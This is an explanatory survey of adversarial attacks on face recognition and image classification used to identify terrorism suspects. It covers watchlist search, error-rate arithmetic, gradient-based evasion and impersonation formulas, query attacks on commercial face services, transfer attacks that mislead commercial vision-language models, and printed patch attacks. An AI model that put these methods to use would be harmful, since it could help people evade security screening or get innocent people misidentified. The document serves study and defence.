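# Adversarial manipulation of image-recognition systems used to identify suspected terrorists

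## How image recognition is used to identify suspected terrorists

Image recognition software identifies people and objects in pictures. In counter-terrorism, police forces, border agencies and intelligence services use it to compare faces with stored photographs of people they already suspect, and to find people, vehicles and weapons in footage that staff don't have time to watch. Almost all of this software now uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of example images rather than following rules written by a programmer.

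These systems make mistakes because of problems such as bad light or an old photograph, but people can also cause errors deliberately. Adversarial manipulation means altering an image, a scene, a stored photograph or the software itself to make the system give a wrong result. The difficulty depends on which part of the system the adversary can access.

### A face search from camera to decision

A camera at a border post, for example, might photograph an arriving traveller. The agency using the camera has a watchlist of people it wants to be alerted about, with reference photographs of at least some of them. These photographs make up the gallery. The new picture of the traveller is the probe, and the search compares it with everyone in the gallery.

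Recognition depends heavily on how the photograph is taken. Grother, Ngan and Watson give the example of underexposure in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, their 2024 slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many cameras record only 256 levels of brightness and dark skin reflects less light, so an underexposed photograph can lack the detail that a recognition algorithm needs. In their illustration, one photograph of a person fails to match, but a better-lit photograph of the same person succeeds.

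Next, a face detector finds the face in the frame and draws a box around it. Detectors respond to anything that looks like a face, so they may find more faces in a photograph than there are people. When NIST (2021) cleaned up the mugshots in its search tests, it removed pictures of tattoos that contained faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs on the wall behind the intended subject. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known Google model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

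The aligned face goes into the recognition network, which turns it into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. During training, engineers feed the network many photographs of many people and adjust it until photographs of one person lie close together and photographs of different people lie far apart. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

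s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system searches by computing such a score between the probe's embedding and each one in the gallery. Each vendor's network produces its own kind of embedding, so an agency that changes or upgrades its algorithm has to recompute every embedding in the gallery.

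Each face-recognition algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so scores from different products cannot be compared directly, and they are not probabilities. Grother's team ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2021 algorithm gave the pair a score of 7438.78 and a 2022 algorithm from another company gave 0.38308, both strong matches on their respective scales. A 2014 algorithm gave a score of 0.562, which meant it had failed to match the photographs.

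The system reports a match when the score is above a threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy. In a false match, the system reports two people as the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse.

The operator usually receives a list of candidates ranked by score. In an example that Grother and colleagues use, a search returns eight candidates with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. An investigator who reviews the full list sees all eight, but a system with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the first and excludes the second by 0.002. An adversary can exploit the threshold because they only need to move a score across it, not make a face unrecognisable.

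A person makes the final decision, and people vary widely in how well they compare unfamiliar faces. The case of Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police wrongly arrested after a face search, shows how a candidate list can mislead them. When the NIST researchers searched the real suspect's photograph against a gallery of 12 million that included Parks, five algorithms ranked Parks first, with weak scores. First place means only that nobody else in the gallery scored higher, and the real culprit may not be in the gallery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a face recognition misidentification.

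### Verification, search and classification

A passport gate uses one-to-one verification, which is simpler than a watchlist check. The traveller claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the gate compares a live photograph with the one on the chip. A watchlist check is a one-to-many search, in which the system compares the probe image with every entry in the gallery without the traveller claiming an identity.

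The number of entries matters because each comparison is another chance of a false match. Suppose that any two strangers have a probability f of matching falsely, and that the comparisons behave independently. A search against N strangers then produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when that product is small.

An algorithm that falsely matches two different people in one of every million comparisons would raise a false alert in about one search in a thousand against a list of 1,000 people, and in nearly one in ten against a list of 100,000. These figures are rough because real comparisons are not independent, and Grother and colleagues note that some one-to-many algorithms keep their false-alarm rates stable as the list grows.

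Models that sort the contents of aerial or street footage draw boxes around things in the frame and give each box a confidence score and a label from a fixed list, such as person, truck or boat. They have no gallery to match against. The Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, applied such models to drone video. A person filmed from altitude may cover only a few dozen pixels, too few for face matching, so the output is a category rather than a name. Some categories describe something visible, but others, such as soldier or civilian, describe a status that the picture may not show. For those, the model can only rely on whatever tended to appear with the label in its training images.

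### Watchlists and Operation Shams II

An FBI-run, multi-agency centre long known as the Terrorist Screening Center maintains the main American watchlist, the Terrorist Screening Dataset. The National Counterterrorism Center supplies the entries on people with suspected links to international terrorism from a larger classified database. Entries consist mainly of biographic details such as names and dates of birth, with biometrics added if the government has a photograph, fingerprints or an iris scan of the person. The Department of Homeland Security keeps a separate biometric database that officers can use to check travellers. A watchlist may therefore contain many people whom image recognition cannot identify because the government has no image of them.

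INTERPOL keeps databases and circulates notices through which national police forces exchange information, but it does not make arrests itself. INTERPOL's *West Africa border security operation targets Foreign Terrorist Fighters* illustrates how facial recognition can lead to an arrest. During a 2024 operation that used facial recognition to identify suspected terrorists, Togo issued a Blue Notice, which requests information about a person's identity, location or activities. Officers in Burkina Faso later arrested the person named in the notice.

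Operation Shams II, held in Tunis from 1 to 5 June 2026, applied the same technology to a much larger set of images. According to INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026), 28 specialised officers and experts from 11 countries extracted 108,076 facial images from visual content that jihadist groups had published. AI agents and AI-generated scripts automated parts of the collection, removed duplicates and checked image quality. That left 6,362 unique, high-quality faces for INTERPOL's Facial Recognition System, and trained officers and analysts reviewed the AI output. A large intelligence dataset on terrorism suspects from INTERPOL's bureau in Baghdad added hundreds more images.

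allAfrica's *À Tunis, INTERPOL mobilise l'IA pour identifier 126 combattants terroristes étrangers* (2026) lists the participants in the operation as Tunisia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Iraq, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The operation had European Union funding and support from the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism. INTERPOL had launched the recognition system in 2016, according to TechRadar's *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images* (2026).

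INTERPOL had identified 126 foreign terrorist fighters, people who travel abroad to join a terrorist group, by the time it announced the results on 18 September. According to dpa-AFX's *Interpol Identifies Suspected Terrorists With AI Help*, thousands of images had yet to be processed, and INTERPOL was loading the new data into its databases. The article also reports that leads from the operation were already supporting court proceedings, including a case against two suspects in detention.

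The ratio of 126 to 6,362, about 2%, is not a success rate, because the images from Baghdad went into the same process, the work was unfinished, and the software could not match a person who had no photograph in INTERPOL's gallery. The operation yields no false-match rate either, because INTERPOL did not say how many wrong candidates its officers rejected. TechRadar points out that INTERPOL also has not said which AI agents or models did the filtering, or whose they were. The filter removed about 94% of the faces before recognition began. Most of those were presumably duplicates or blurs, but any face removed in error never reached the recognition stage.

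Jihadist groups chose, edited and published the pictures. No public account suggests that anyone altered them to mislead face recognition, and propaganda has other purposes. But in this kind of work, the people under investigation control the input and can change individual pixels, and some of the images they publish may become reference material for later searches.

### How accurate the searches are

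NIST runs the standard public tests and reports two error rates for one-to-many search. The miss rate is how often a search for someone in the gallery fails to return that person. The false-alert rate is how often a search for someone not in the gallery returns anyone. NIST writes the miss rate as a function of the gallery size, the number of candidates examined and the threshold, so a claim of "99% accuracy" is close to meaningless without those three values.

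Image-recognition systems now miss very few matches in good photographs. NEC (2026), the Japanese electronics company, reported a miss rate of 0.06% in NIST's results of 13 February 2026, with a gallery of 12 million people. CiOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing*, on the company's 2025 result of 0.07%, explains that the figure measures misses on police mugshots at a fixed false-positive rate. In August, NEC's French rival IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place on the 12-million gallery. It also said it had cut its errors in NIST's test of visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but didn't give the rate. Miss rates have fallen quickly. In the NIST slides, one American developer's miss rate on a gallery of 1.6 million fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with the false-alert rate at 1%.

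A mugshot is about the best picture police ever get, because it is frontal and evenly lit and the subject is standing still. Accuracy on poor photographs can't be summarised in a single number, because the errors depend on what is wrong with the photograph. Modern algorithms can handle some defects that used to prevent identification. In a demonstration by Grother and colleagues with a gallery of 12 million, searches ranked the right person first, with a high score, from photographs with sunglasses, with heavy shadow, and with the head turned by as much as 90 degrees. Searches from other photographs in the same demonstration did badly. For one photograph, the right person ranked outside the top 50, and for another, only one algorithm succeeded, placing the right person at rank 15.

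Face recognition also becomes less accurate as photographs age. A February 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI was tested on a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. For people whose gallery picture dated from their teens, and whose two photographs were taken ten years apart, the miss rates were 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males. Miss rates were lowest for adults between 30 and 60. Newer algorithms have probably improved on those figures. But the problem still matters for watchlists, because they contain people such as those who left home at sixteen to join an armed group and whose only official photograph is on a school-age identity card.

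According to the slides, a face-recognition search will succeed "100% of the time" if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the stored picture is not too old, the image has limited quality problems, and nobody has manipulated the image. NEC's 0.06% figure applies only when the image has not been manipulated.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts when very few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Suppose that 1,000,000 travellers pass a camera and 50 of them are listed. Suppose also that the system misses 5% of listed people, which is plausible with mediocre photographs, and raises a false alert on 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The system would correctly flag about 48 people and wrongly flag about 1,000.

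The system catches 95% of the 50, which is 47.5, or about 48 people. It also raises alerts on 0.1% of the other 999,950, which is about 1,000 people. Of roughly 1,050 alerts, 48 are right. That is about 4.5%. In general, with p for the share of listed people in the crowd, m for the miss rate and a for the false-alert rate, the share of alerts that are right is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

Because p is only 0.00005 here, the share of alerts that are correct depends far more on the false-alert rate than on the miss rate. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to NEC's 0.06% would raise that share only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alert rate to 0.01% would raise it to about a third, and cutting it to 0.001% would raise it to more than four fifths. The usual way to lower the false-alert rate with a given algorithm is to raise the threshold, but the system then misses more listed people.

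An average rate also hides differences between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates can differ between groups by a factor of up to a thousand, even on well-taken photographs, with higher rates among women, the elderly and people of African or Asian origin. Some Chinese-developed algorithms had their lowest rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a cause. The researchers name watchlists among the applications most affected, because nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the list. A false-alert rate of 0.1% across all travellers could therefore mean almost no false alerts for one group and frequent ones for another.

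### What an adversary might want, and where to interfere

The most obvious aim is evasion, in which a listed person avoids being matched by getting a score below the threshold or a place so far down the candidate list that no reviewer looks. Evasion is hard to notice because a miss generates no alert. In the example above, one successful evader would reduce the number of correct alerts from 48 to 47, but nobody at the border knows that there were 50 listed travellers. According to the NIST slides, testing live systems presents the same problem because the tester doesn't know who the impostors are "and may not find out".

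Impersonation has the opposite aim, which is to match somebody else. It is the natural aim at a passport gate, which opens when the match score is high. An adversary could also use impersonation to make an innocent person's face match a suspect's record, or to make a suspect's picture lead to an innocent person's name. The Parks case shows that a wrongful arrest can happen without an attacker, so an attacker who could choose the victim would be exploiting an existing weakness.

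An adversary might try to wear out the reviewers without targeting any particular face. If someone could raise the false-alert rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.5%, officers would face 5,000 false alerts for the same 48 true ones, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. The agency would then have to hire more reviewers, spend less time on each alert, or raise the threshold. Either of the last two would help a listed traveller avoid detection. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a documented incident.

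An adversary can pursue these aims at several points in the pipeline. One who controls the image file can change its pixels to produce an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model err. One without access to the file can change the scene in front of the lens, for instance with a mask or a printed face, in what is called a presentation attack. Adversaries can also target the gallery. A bad reference photograph spoils every later search for that person, and it may have entered the gallery years earlier through an ordinary passport application.

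Attackers can also interfere with a system before it is finished. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or the gallery it compares images against. Someone with access to the model's weights, the millions of learned numbers that determine its output, can change its behaviour directly. Either method can leave a backdoor, a hidden fault that acts only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Attacks on these systems require anything from almost no access, for a person who walks past a camera, to the access of an insider at the vendor.

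An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as physical access. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full information about the model, including its architecture, weights and any defences, and can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the adversary cannot see the model's internals. Kilany and Mahfouz write that the attacker then usually builds the adversarial example on a different model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the target. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker needs the target's internals only while training a generator of adversarial images.

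Vendors guard their networks as trade secrets, so police and border systems look like black boxes to an outsider, but it is less clear how much protection this secrecy gives. IDEMIA Public Security says it serves 600 government, state and federal agencies, and NEC supplies face recognition to about 300 airports. If several customers run the same version of a model, an attacker who stole a copy from the least secure of them would have white-box knowledge of the others' systems.

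## How small changes to a digital image mislead a recognition model

An attacker who controls an image file can make a recognition model give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The attack works because a model combines thousands of pixel values, so an attacker who can calculate whether to raise or lower each one can make thousands of tiny effects add up.

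### How tiny changes add up

A very simple model could compute one score from 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), by multiplying each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. If the positive and negative weights are scattered at random, the score for an ordinary picture typically lies within about 0.6 of zero.

An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and changing all 10,000 pixels raises it by 1.0. This is enough to turn most negative scores positive, even though each pixel changes by less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

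Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Ten thousand steps of 0.0001, each up or down at random, typically add up to about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the aligned effect. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour picture of a face at 112 by 112 pixels, a size researchers often use, has 37,632 inputs, so aligned changes would have nearly 200 times the effect of random ones. A model can therefore handle a grainy photograph but fail on one with a much fainter, calculated pattern.

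Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how small changes add up. If a linear score has n inputs, its weights have an average size of m, and no input may change by more than ε, then the score can move by εmn. More inputs make the total effect larger without making any single change easier to see. Training on images with random noise of the same size did little to protect a network against these calculated changes. A network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits still misclassified at least 86.2% after this training.

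### Calculating the change

A neural network has many layers, so no single list of weights connects the pixels to the output. But anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter the output. This list of slopes is called the gradient, and engineers already use gradients to train the network. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, uses the gradient once:

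x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, as +1 or −1, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a panda, with ε equal to the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and Google's GoogLeNet classifier labelled the result a gibbon. With larger changes, the method made another network misclassify 87% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

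Projected gradient descent repeats the calculation in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in a form equivalent to

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of one step. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The fast method is the special case with a single step. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer puts that answer in place of y and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it.

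Repeating the step, as projected gradient descent does, makes the attack much stronger. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues trained a standard network that labelled 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026). Projected gradient descent cut that to 3.7% without changing any pixel by more than 3 levels out of 255. Mądry's team started the search from 100,000 random points around a single image, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, and built a defence, adversarial training, on that idea.

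### Moving a face's embedding

The loss in these formulas needs a correct label from a fixed list. A face-recognition model usually has no label for the person in front of it because, as *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) points out, the people it meets in use were not in its training data. Attackers therefore work on the embedding. Write φ(x) for the embedding of image x, δ for the change to the pixels, and s for the cosine similarity defined earlier. The two aims then become:

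evasion: make s(φ(x + δ), φ(r)) as small as possible

impersonation: make s(φ(x + δ), φ(t)) as large as possible

In the evasion formula, r is a reference photograph of the person in x. In the impersonation formula, t is a photograph of the person the attacker wants to match. No element of δ may exceed ε, and the attack succeeds when the score crosses the threshold. The gradient methods work as before, but use the similarity instead of the loss.

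An attacker does not need the agency's stored photograph to evade recognition. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018), which deals with image search in general, describes an attack that pushes the new image's embedding towards the opposite of its original direction. This lowers the image's similarity to every picture whose embedding was close to the original, including pictures the attacker has never seen.

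An altered photograph that matches somebody else can still match the attacker. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most altered faces that achieved impersonation in a black-box test still failed at evasion. The embeddings of unrelated faces lie at roughly right angles to each other, and *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems accept a match at angles of up to about 70 degrees. An embedding halfway between two unrelated people is about 45 degrees from each, so it matches both. A listed traveller gains little from matching an innocent person if the altered photograph also matches the traveller's own entry. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) therefore argues that people who want to avoid recognition should aim for evasion directly.

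### Attacks without a copy of the model

An attacker who lacks the model's weights can run the gradient methods on a substitute model and rely on the altered image to mislead the target too. Szegedy's team found in 2013 that adversarial examples made on one network often misled others with a different number of layers or different training images. For faces, *FACESEC* (2021) found that an attacker gained considerably more from knowing the target's architecture than from knowing its training data. Many researchers now calculate the change on several substitute models at once, so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of any one model.

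An attacker can instead query the target system itself, by submitting an image, reading the similarity score, trying small variations and keeping those that move the score in the desired direction. This method needs no gradients, but the system must return scores, often for thousands of queries. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used about 10,000 queries to design a visible grey patch that covers part of the face. They cite Microsoft's limits for its commercial face service, which are 20 requests a minute on the free tier and 10 a second by default for paying customers. At those rates, 10,000 queries would take over eight hours on the free tier or about 17 minutes for a paying customer. A traveller at a border sees no score and can't make 10,000 attempts.

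When the researchers added the patch digitally to test photographs, it evaded ArcFace, the openly available model they had queried, in 80.7% of cases, and FaceNet, which they had not queried, in 86.4%. The FaceNet figure probably overstates how well the patch transfers between models, because FaceNet seems to be easily disrupted by anything that covers that part of the face. A patch of skin copied from a stranger's photograph evaded FaceNet in 68.2% of cases but ArcFace in only 5.7%, so the ArcFace figure is better evidence that the search worked.

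### Why an unknown gallery is a harder target

In closed-set recognition, a model uses the same list of labels in training and in use, such as truck, boat and person for aerial footage. An attacker who knows the list can choose a wrong label and calculate changes to the image that lead the model to it. In open-set recognition, as *RADAP* (2023) explains, the system measures similarity between images and may encounter people who were not in its training data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) notes that most published attacks, even those on face recognition, assumed a fixed set of identities known at training time. High success rates in such tests are weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a watchlist search.

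*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) states that an altered probe evades a search that ranks candidates only if it lies closer to some other person's photograph than to every photograph of the attacker in the gallery. An agency may hold several photographs of the attacker, taken years apart, and the attacker may not know which ones. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022), attackers whose own faces were in the gallery tried to evade recognition, but the systems still identified them correctly. Some of their impersonations worked, mainly when the attacker and the victim already looked alike.

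A large gallery helps the attacker when the system shows a short list of candidates without a threshold, because it contains more strangers who might outrank the true match. If the system reports everyone above a threshold, the attacker has to bring the score for each of their own photographs in the gallery below it, however many strangers score higher.

Impersonation is harder still if the attacker doesn't know who is in the gallery, because there is no photograph t to aim at. Some researchers have tried to make "master faces", single images that match many people at once. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), which proposes its own attack, none of the earlier master faces did better in this situation than an ordinary stranger's photograph. A stranger's chance of success in Q attempts is at most about Q times the false match rate, or 0.003% for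 30 attempts at a rate of one in a million.

### Competing explanations of the weakness

Researchers first suspected that small changes misled networks because the networks were too irregular or had memorised their training images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks were too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, so the εmn rule applies at least approximately. The success of a one-step attack fits this account well.

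Later measurements fit the linear explanation less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. If the strict version of the explanation were right, both images would lie in one region where the network behaves linearly, but the line crossed more boundaries between such regions than lines in random directions did. The one-step attack can still work because the slope at the original image only has to point in roughly the right direction.

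In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed this weakness to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people do not use, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them anyway. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled the photograph with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

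The new network, trained on the relabelled pictures, got 63.3% right when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random. It got 43.7% right when they had replaced every label with that of the next class, so that everything a person would recognise in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would have scored 10%. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes. This would also explain why an altered image that misleads one model can mislead another, because models trained separately on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns. In a test with five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also misled most often by images altered to fool a different model.

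*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are. It argues that if they were as good as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns at all.

The 2026 work by Crawford and colleagues suggests that some attacks use patterns in the data, while others exploit blind spots in one particular network. The team trained four extra copies of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting points. If an altered image also changed the copies' answers, it was probably using patterns in the data. If the copies' answers hardly changed, the attack had found a blind spot in the original network's weights. With changes of at most 1 level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful examples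 moved the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, compared with only 0.2% at 8 levels.

The faintest attacks often exploit quirks found only in the model they were designed against, so an attacker without a copy of the target probably needs to make larger changes to the image. The experiments used small photographs of objects and house numbers, so applying their results to faces is an inference. None of the explanations gives reason to expect that better accuracy will remove the weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues mathematically that most convolutional networks, a type long standard for images, have it.

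### Recent results against face recognition

Researchers who want to protect people from unwanted searches publish many of the strongest evasion methods. Yahn and colleagues designed theirs for people who post photographs online. It uses a single photograph of a person to produce one faint mask, which that person can then add to other pictures. The team calculated the masks on ArcFace and ran one-to-many searches with six models, including ArcFace. On average, the right person did not rank first in 85.4% of searches and did not appear in the top five in 79.3%. On the other five models, the share of searches in which the right person did not rank first ranged from 77.2% to 96.9%.

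The drop from 85.4% to 79.3% shows that a longer candidate list recovers some of the missed people, and an investigator who reads 50 names would presumably find more. The method also uses photographs from a gallery to choose which way to push the embedding. An outsider doesn't have the photographs on a secret watchlist, though another large collection of faces might work instead.

*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) attempted impersonation by using an image generator to edit the face itself, including the jawline and eye shape, while keeping the picture realistic. The researchers took 1,000 source photographs from each of two public collections and tried to make each match one of five target people. They tested four recognition models, calculating the edits for each test on the other three. The edited pictures matched the target in 85.9% of cases, compared with 4.3% for unedited pictures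 and 69.6% for the best method that only added faint noise. FaceNet was the most resistant model, matching 63.4% of the edited pictures to the target.

Those rates depend on a lenient threshold, at which each model falsely accepts 1% of strangers. At that setting, a search against a watchlist of 1,000 people would return about ten wrong names for every innocent traveller. A usable threshold would be much stricter, and the study gives no success rate for one.

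Kim and colleagues tested a strict threshold on Amazon's commercial CompareFaces service. They generated faces that the service matched to the target but that looked like a different person, often of another sex or race. Their method relies on the regular structure of embeddings. If the attacker knows how similar the target is to each face in a fixed set, those scores work like coordinates, and a generator can build a new face at nearly the same position. The set contained 100 faces, so each attack needed 100 comparisons, all chosen in advance. Before any attacks, the researchers calibrated the method once by having the service compare the faces in the set with each other.

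The team tested this on a public collection of celebrity portraits, with and without the queries. Amazon sets a default threshold of 0.8 and recommends 0.99 for law enforcement. The ranges cover five versions of the attack, each generating faces of a different sex or race.

| Threshold | Transfer only, no queries | With 100 score queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22.2–62.8% | 92.0–99.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.2–6.6% | 8.6–41.0% |

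On FairFace, a more varied collection, the best version with queries succeeded in 93.9% of cases at the default threshold and 13.7% at the strict one. Transfer without queries almost never worked there. Access to the scores therefore helps an attacker a great deal, and a strict threshold removes most but not all of that advantage. The paper's mathematics also supports this. For embeddings of d numbers and a threshold of τ, the attacker needs at least about dτ² comparisons, so doubling the threshold quadruples that minimum, though it also causes the system to miss more true matches.

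### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. An agency could use one to describe or sort large amounts of footage. These models also turn the image into lists of numbers before they answer. An attacker can change the pixels until those numbers resemble the ones for a different picture.

Some models are much easier to mislead than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attempts to make small, openly available models treat one randomly chosen image as another. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when it used larger changes, but about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision.

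Attacks on commercial models rely on transfer, in which images altered to mislead one model also mislead another. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), images altered using the open model ALBEF misled Claude 3.5 in 67.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 67.5%. An attack counted as successful if the model's caption no longer matched the picture closely enough, which is easier to achieve than making the model describe something the attacker has chosen. Both models are now old.

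Newer models were harder to mislead in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026). An existing attack called SGA succeeded about 69% of the time on the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, but 33% on GPT-5 nano and 47% on GPT-5 mini. The paper's own attack succeeded 69% to 94% of the time on three open models. In these tests, the researchers altered both the image and the accompanying text, then asked the model whether the two matched. Someone who publishes a photograph doesn't write the analyst's question, so the success rates for altering the image alone would probably be lower.

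Altered images can also mislead more capable models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. The researchers queried the models through ordinary browser interfaces. These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that an outsider can sometimes choose what a model reports.

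An attack that changes one detail may be more useful to an adversary than one that changes the whole description, because a reviewer is less likely to notice it. *ADVEDM* (2025), a paper on robots that rely on vision-language models, describes two attacks that change how a model perceives a chosen object in a scene. On 100 images sent to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the attacks were roughly 20% and 30% less successful than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the model, but they still worked to a notable degree. Hiding a weapon from an automated description of a video frame appears to be a similar task, though the researchers used everyday photographs.

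### The attacker must control the file after capture

All these attacks require the altered pixels to reach the model. A traveller in front of a border camera can't set the value of each pixel, because the camera creates the file and sends it straight to the agency's system. The sensor also discards differences smaller than one brightness level, and changes in distance, angle and light would distort a fine pattern. *FACESEC* compared attacks restricted to things a person could wear, such as glasses frames or stickers, with direct changes to the image file in an open-set test of impersonation with 100 pairs of faces. Without knowledge of the model, the wearable attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, while projected gradient descent on the file succeeded far more often.

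The risk is therefore greatest where an agency analyses files that other people supply, such as propaganda pictures collected from the internet, photographs from social media, and portraits that applicants upload for official documents. Kim and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on dating apps. They uploaded generated faces as profile pictures and then passed the apps' live video checks with their own, unaltered faces. The accounts received verification badges although the profile pictures looked like other people. The researchers did not need to interfere with the live camera because they controlled the picture that the app compared with the video.

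Changes made to a file on its way to the agency may weaken the adversarial pattern but won't reliably remove it. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to their adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those designed to mislead only one copy of a network went back to the correct label. The images that survive such changes are therefore mostly those that transfer between models, which is the kind an outsider would have to use.

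## Altering what the camera sees

An attacker who cannot alter the image file can still change what the camera photographs by wearing something, painting something or placing a printed pattern in the scene. Researchers call these physical attacks. They suit a traveller at a border or a driver under a drone, but a pattern that works in digital tests often fails once someone prints it and moves around with it.

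### What the camera does to a pattern

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and they print many others slightly wrong. The light in the room then tints the print, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise and the camera's software compresses the result. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured part of this distortion in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Their digital changes to photographs misled a face-recognition network every time while altering each pixel of the face by an average of only 1.7 brightness levels. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in caused an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as large as the changes that a printed attack would need to preserve.

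Distance removes detail too. An object of width W at distance d is about fW/d pixels wide in the image, where f is a constant of the camera, so doubling the distance halves the object's width and leaves a quarter as many pixels covering it. A pattern 80 pixels wide at 2 metres is 10 pixels wide at 16 metres. Turning it 60 degrees away from the camera halves its width again.

Physical attackers usually compensate by no longer trying to hide the change. They alter a small area, called a patch, as much as they like instead of altering every pixel slightly.

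### Optimising over many conditions

A patch also has to work from more than one viewpoint. The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe as the standard method for designing physical attacks. The attacker simulates many conditions and looks for one pattern that works well on average. For evasion, in the notation used earlier, the attacker chooses the pattern p that minimises

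E_c [ s(φ(c(A(x, p))), φ(r)) ]

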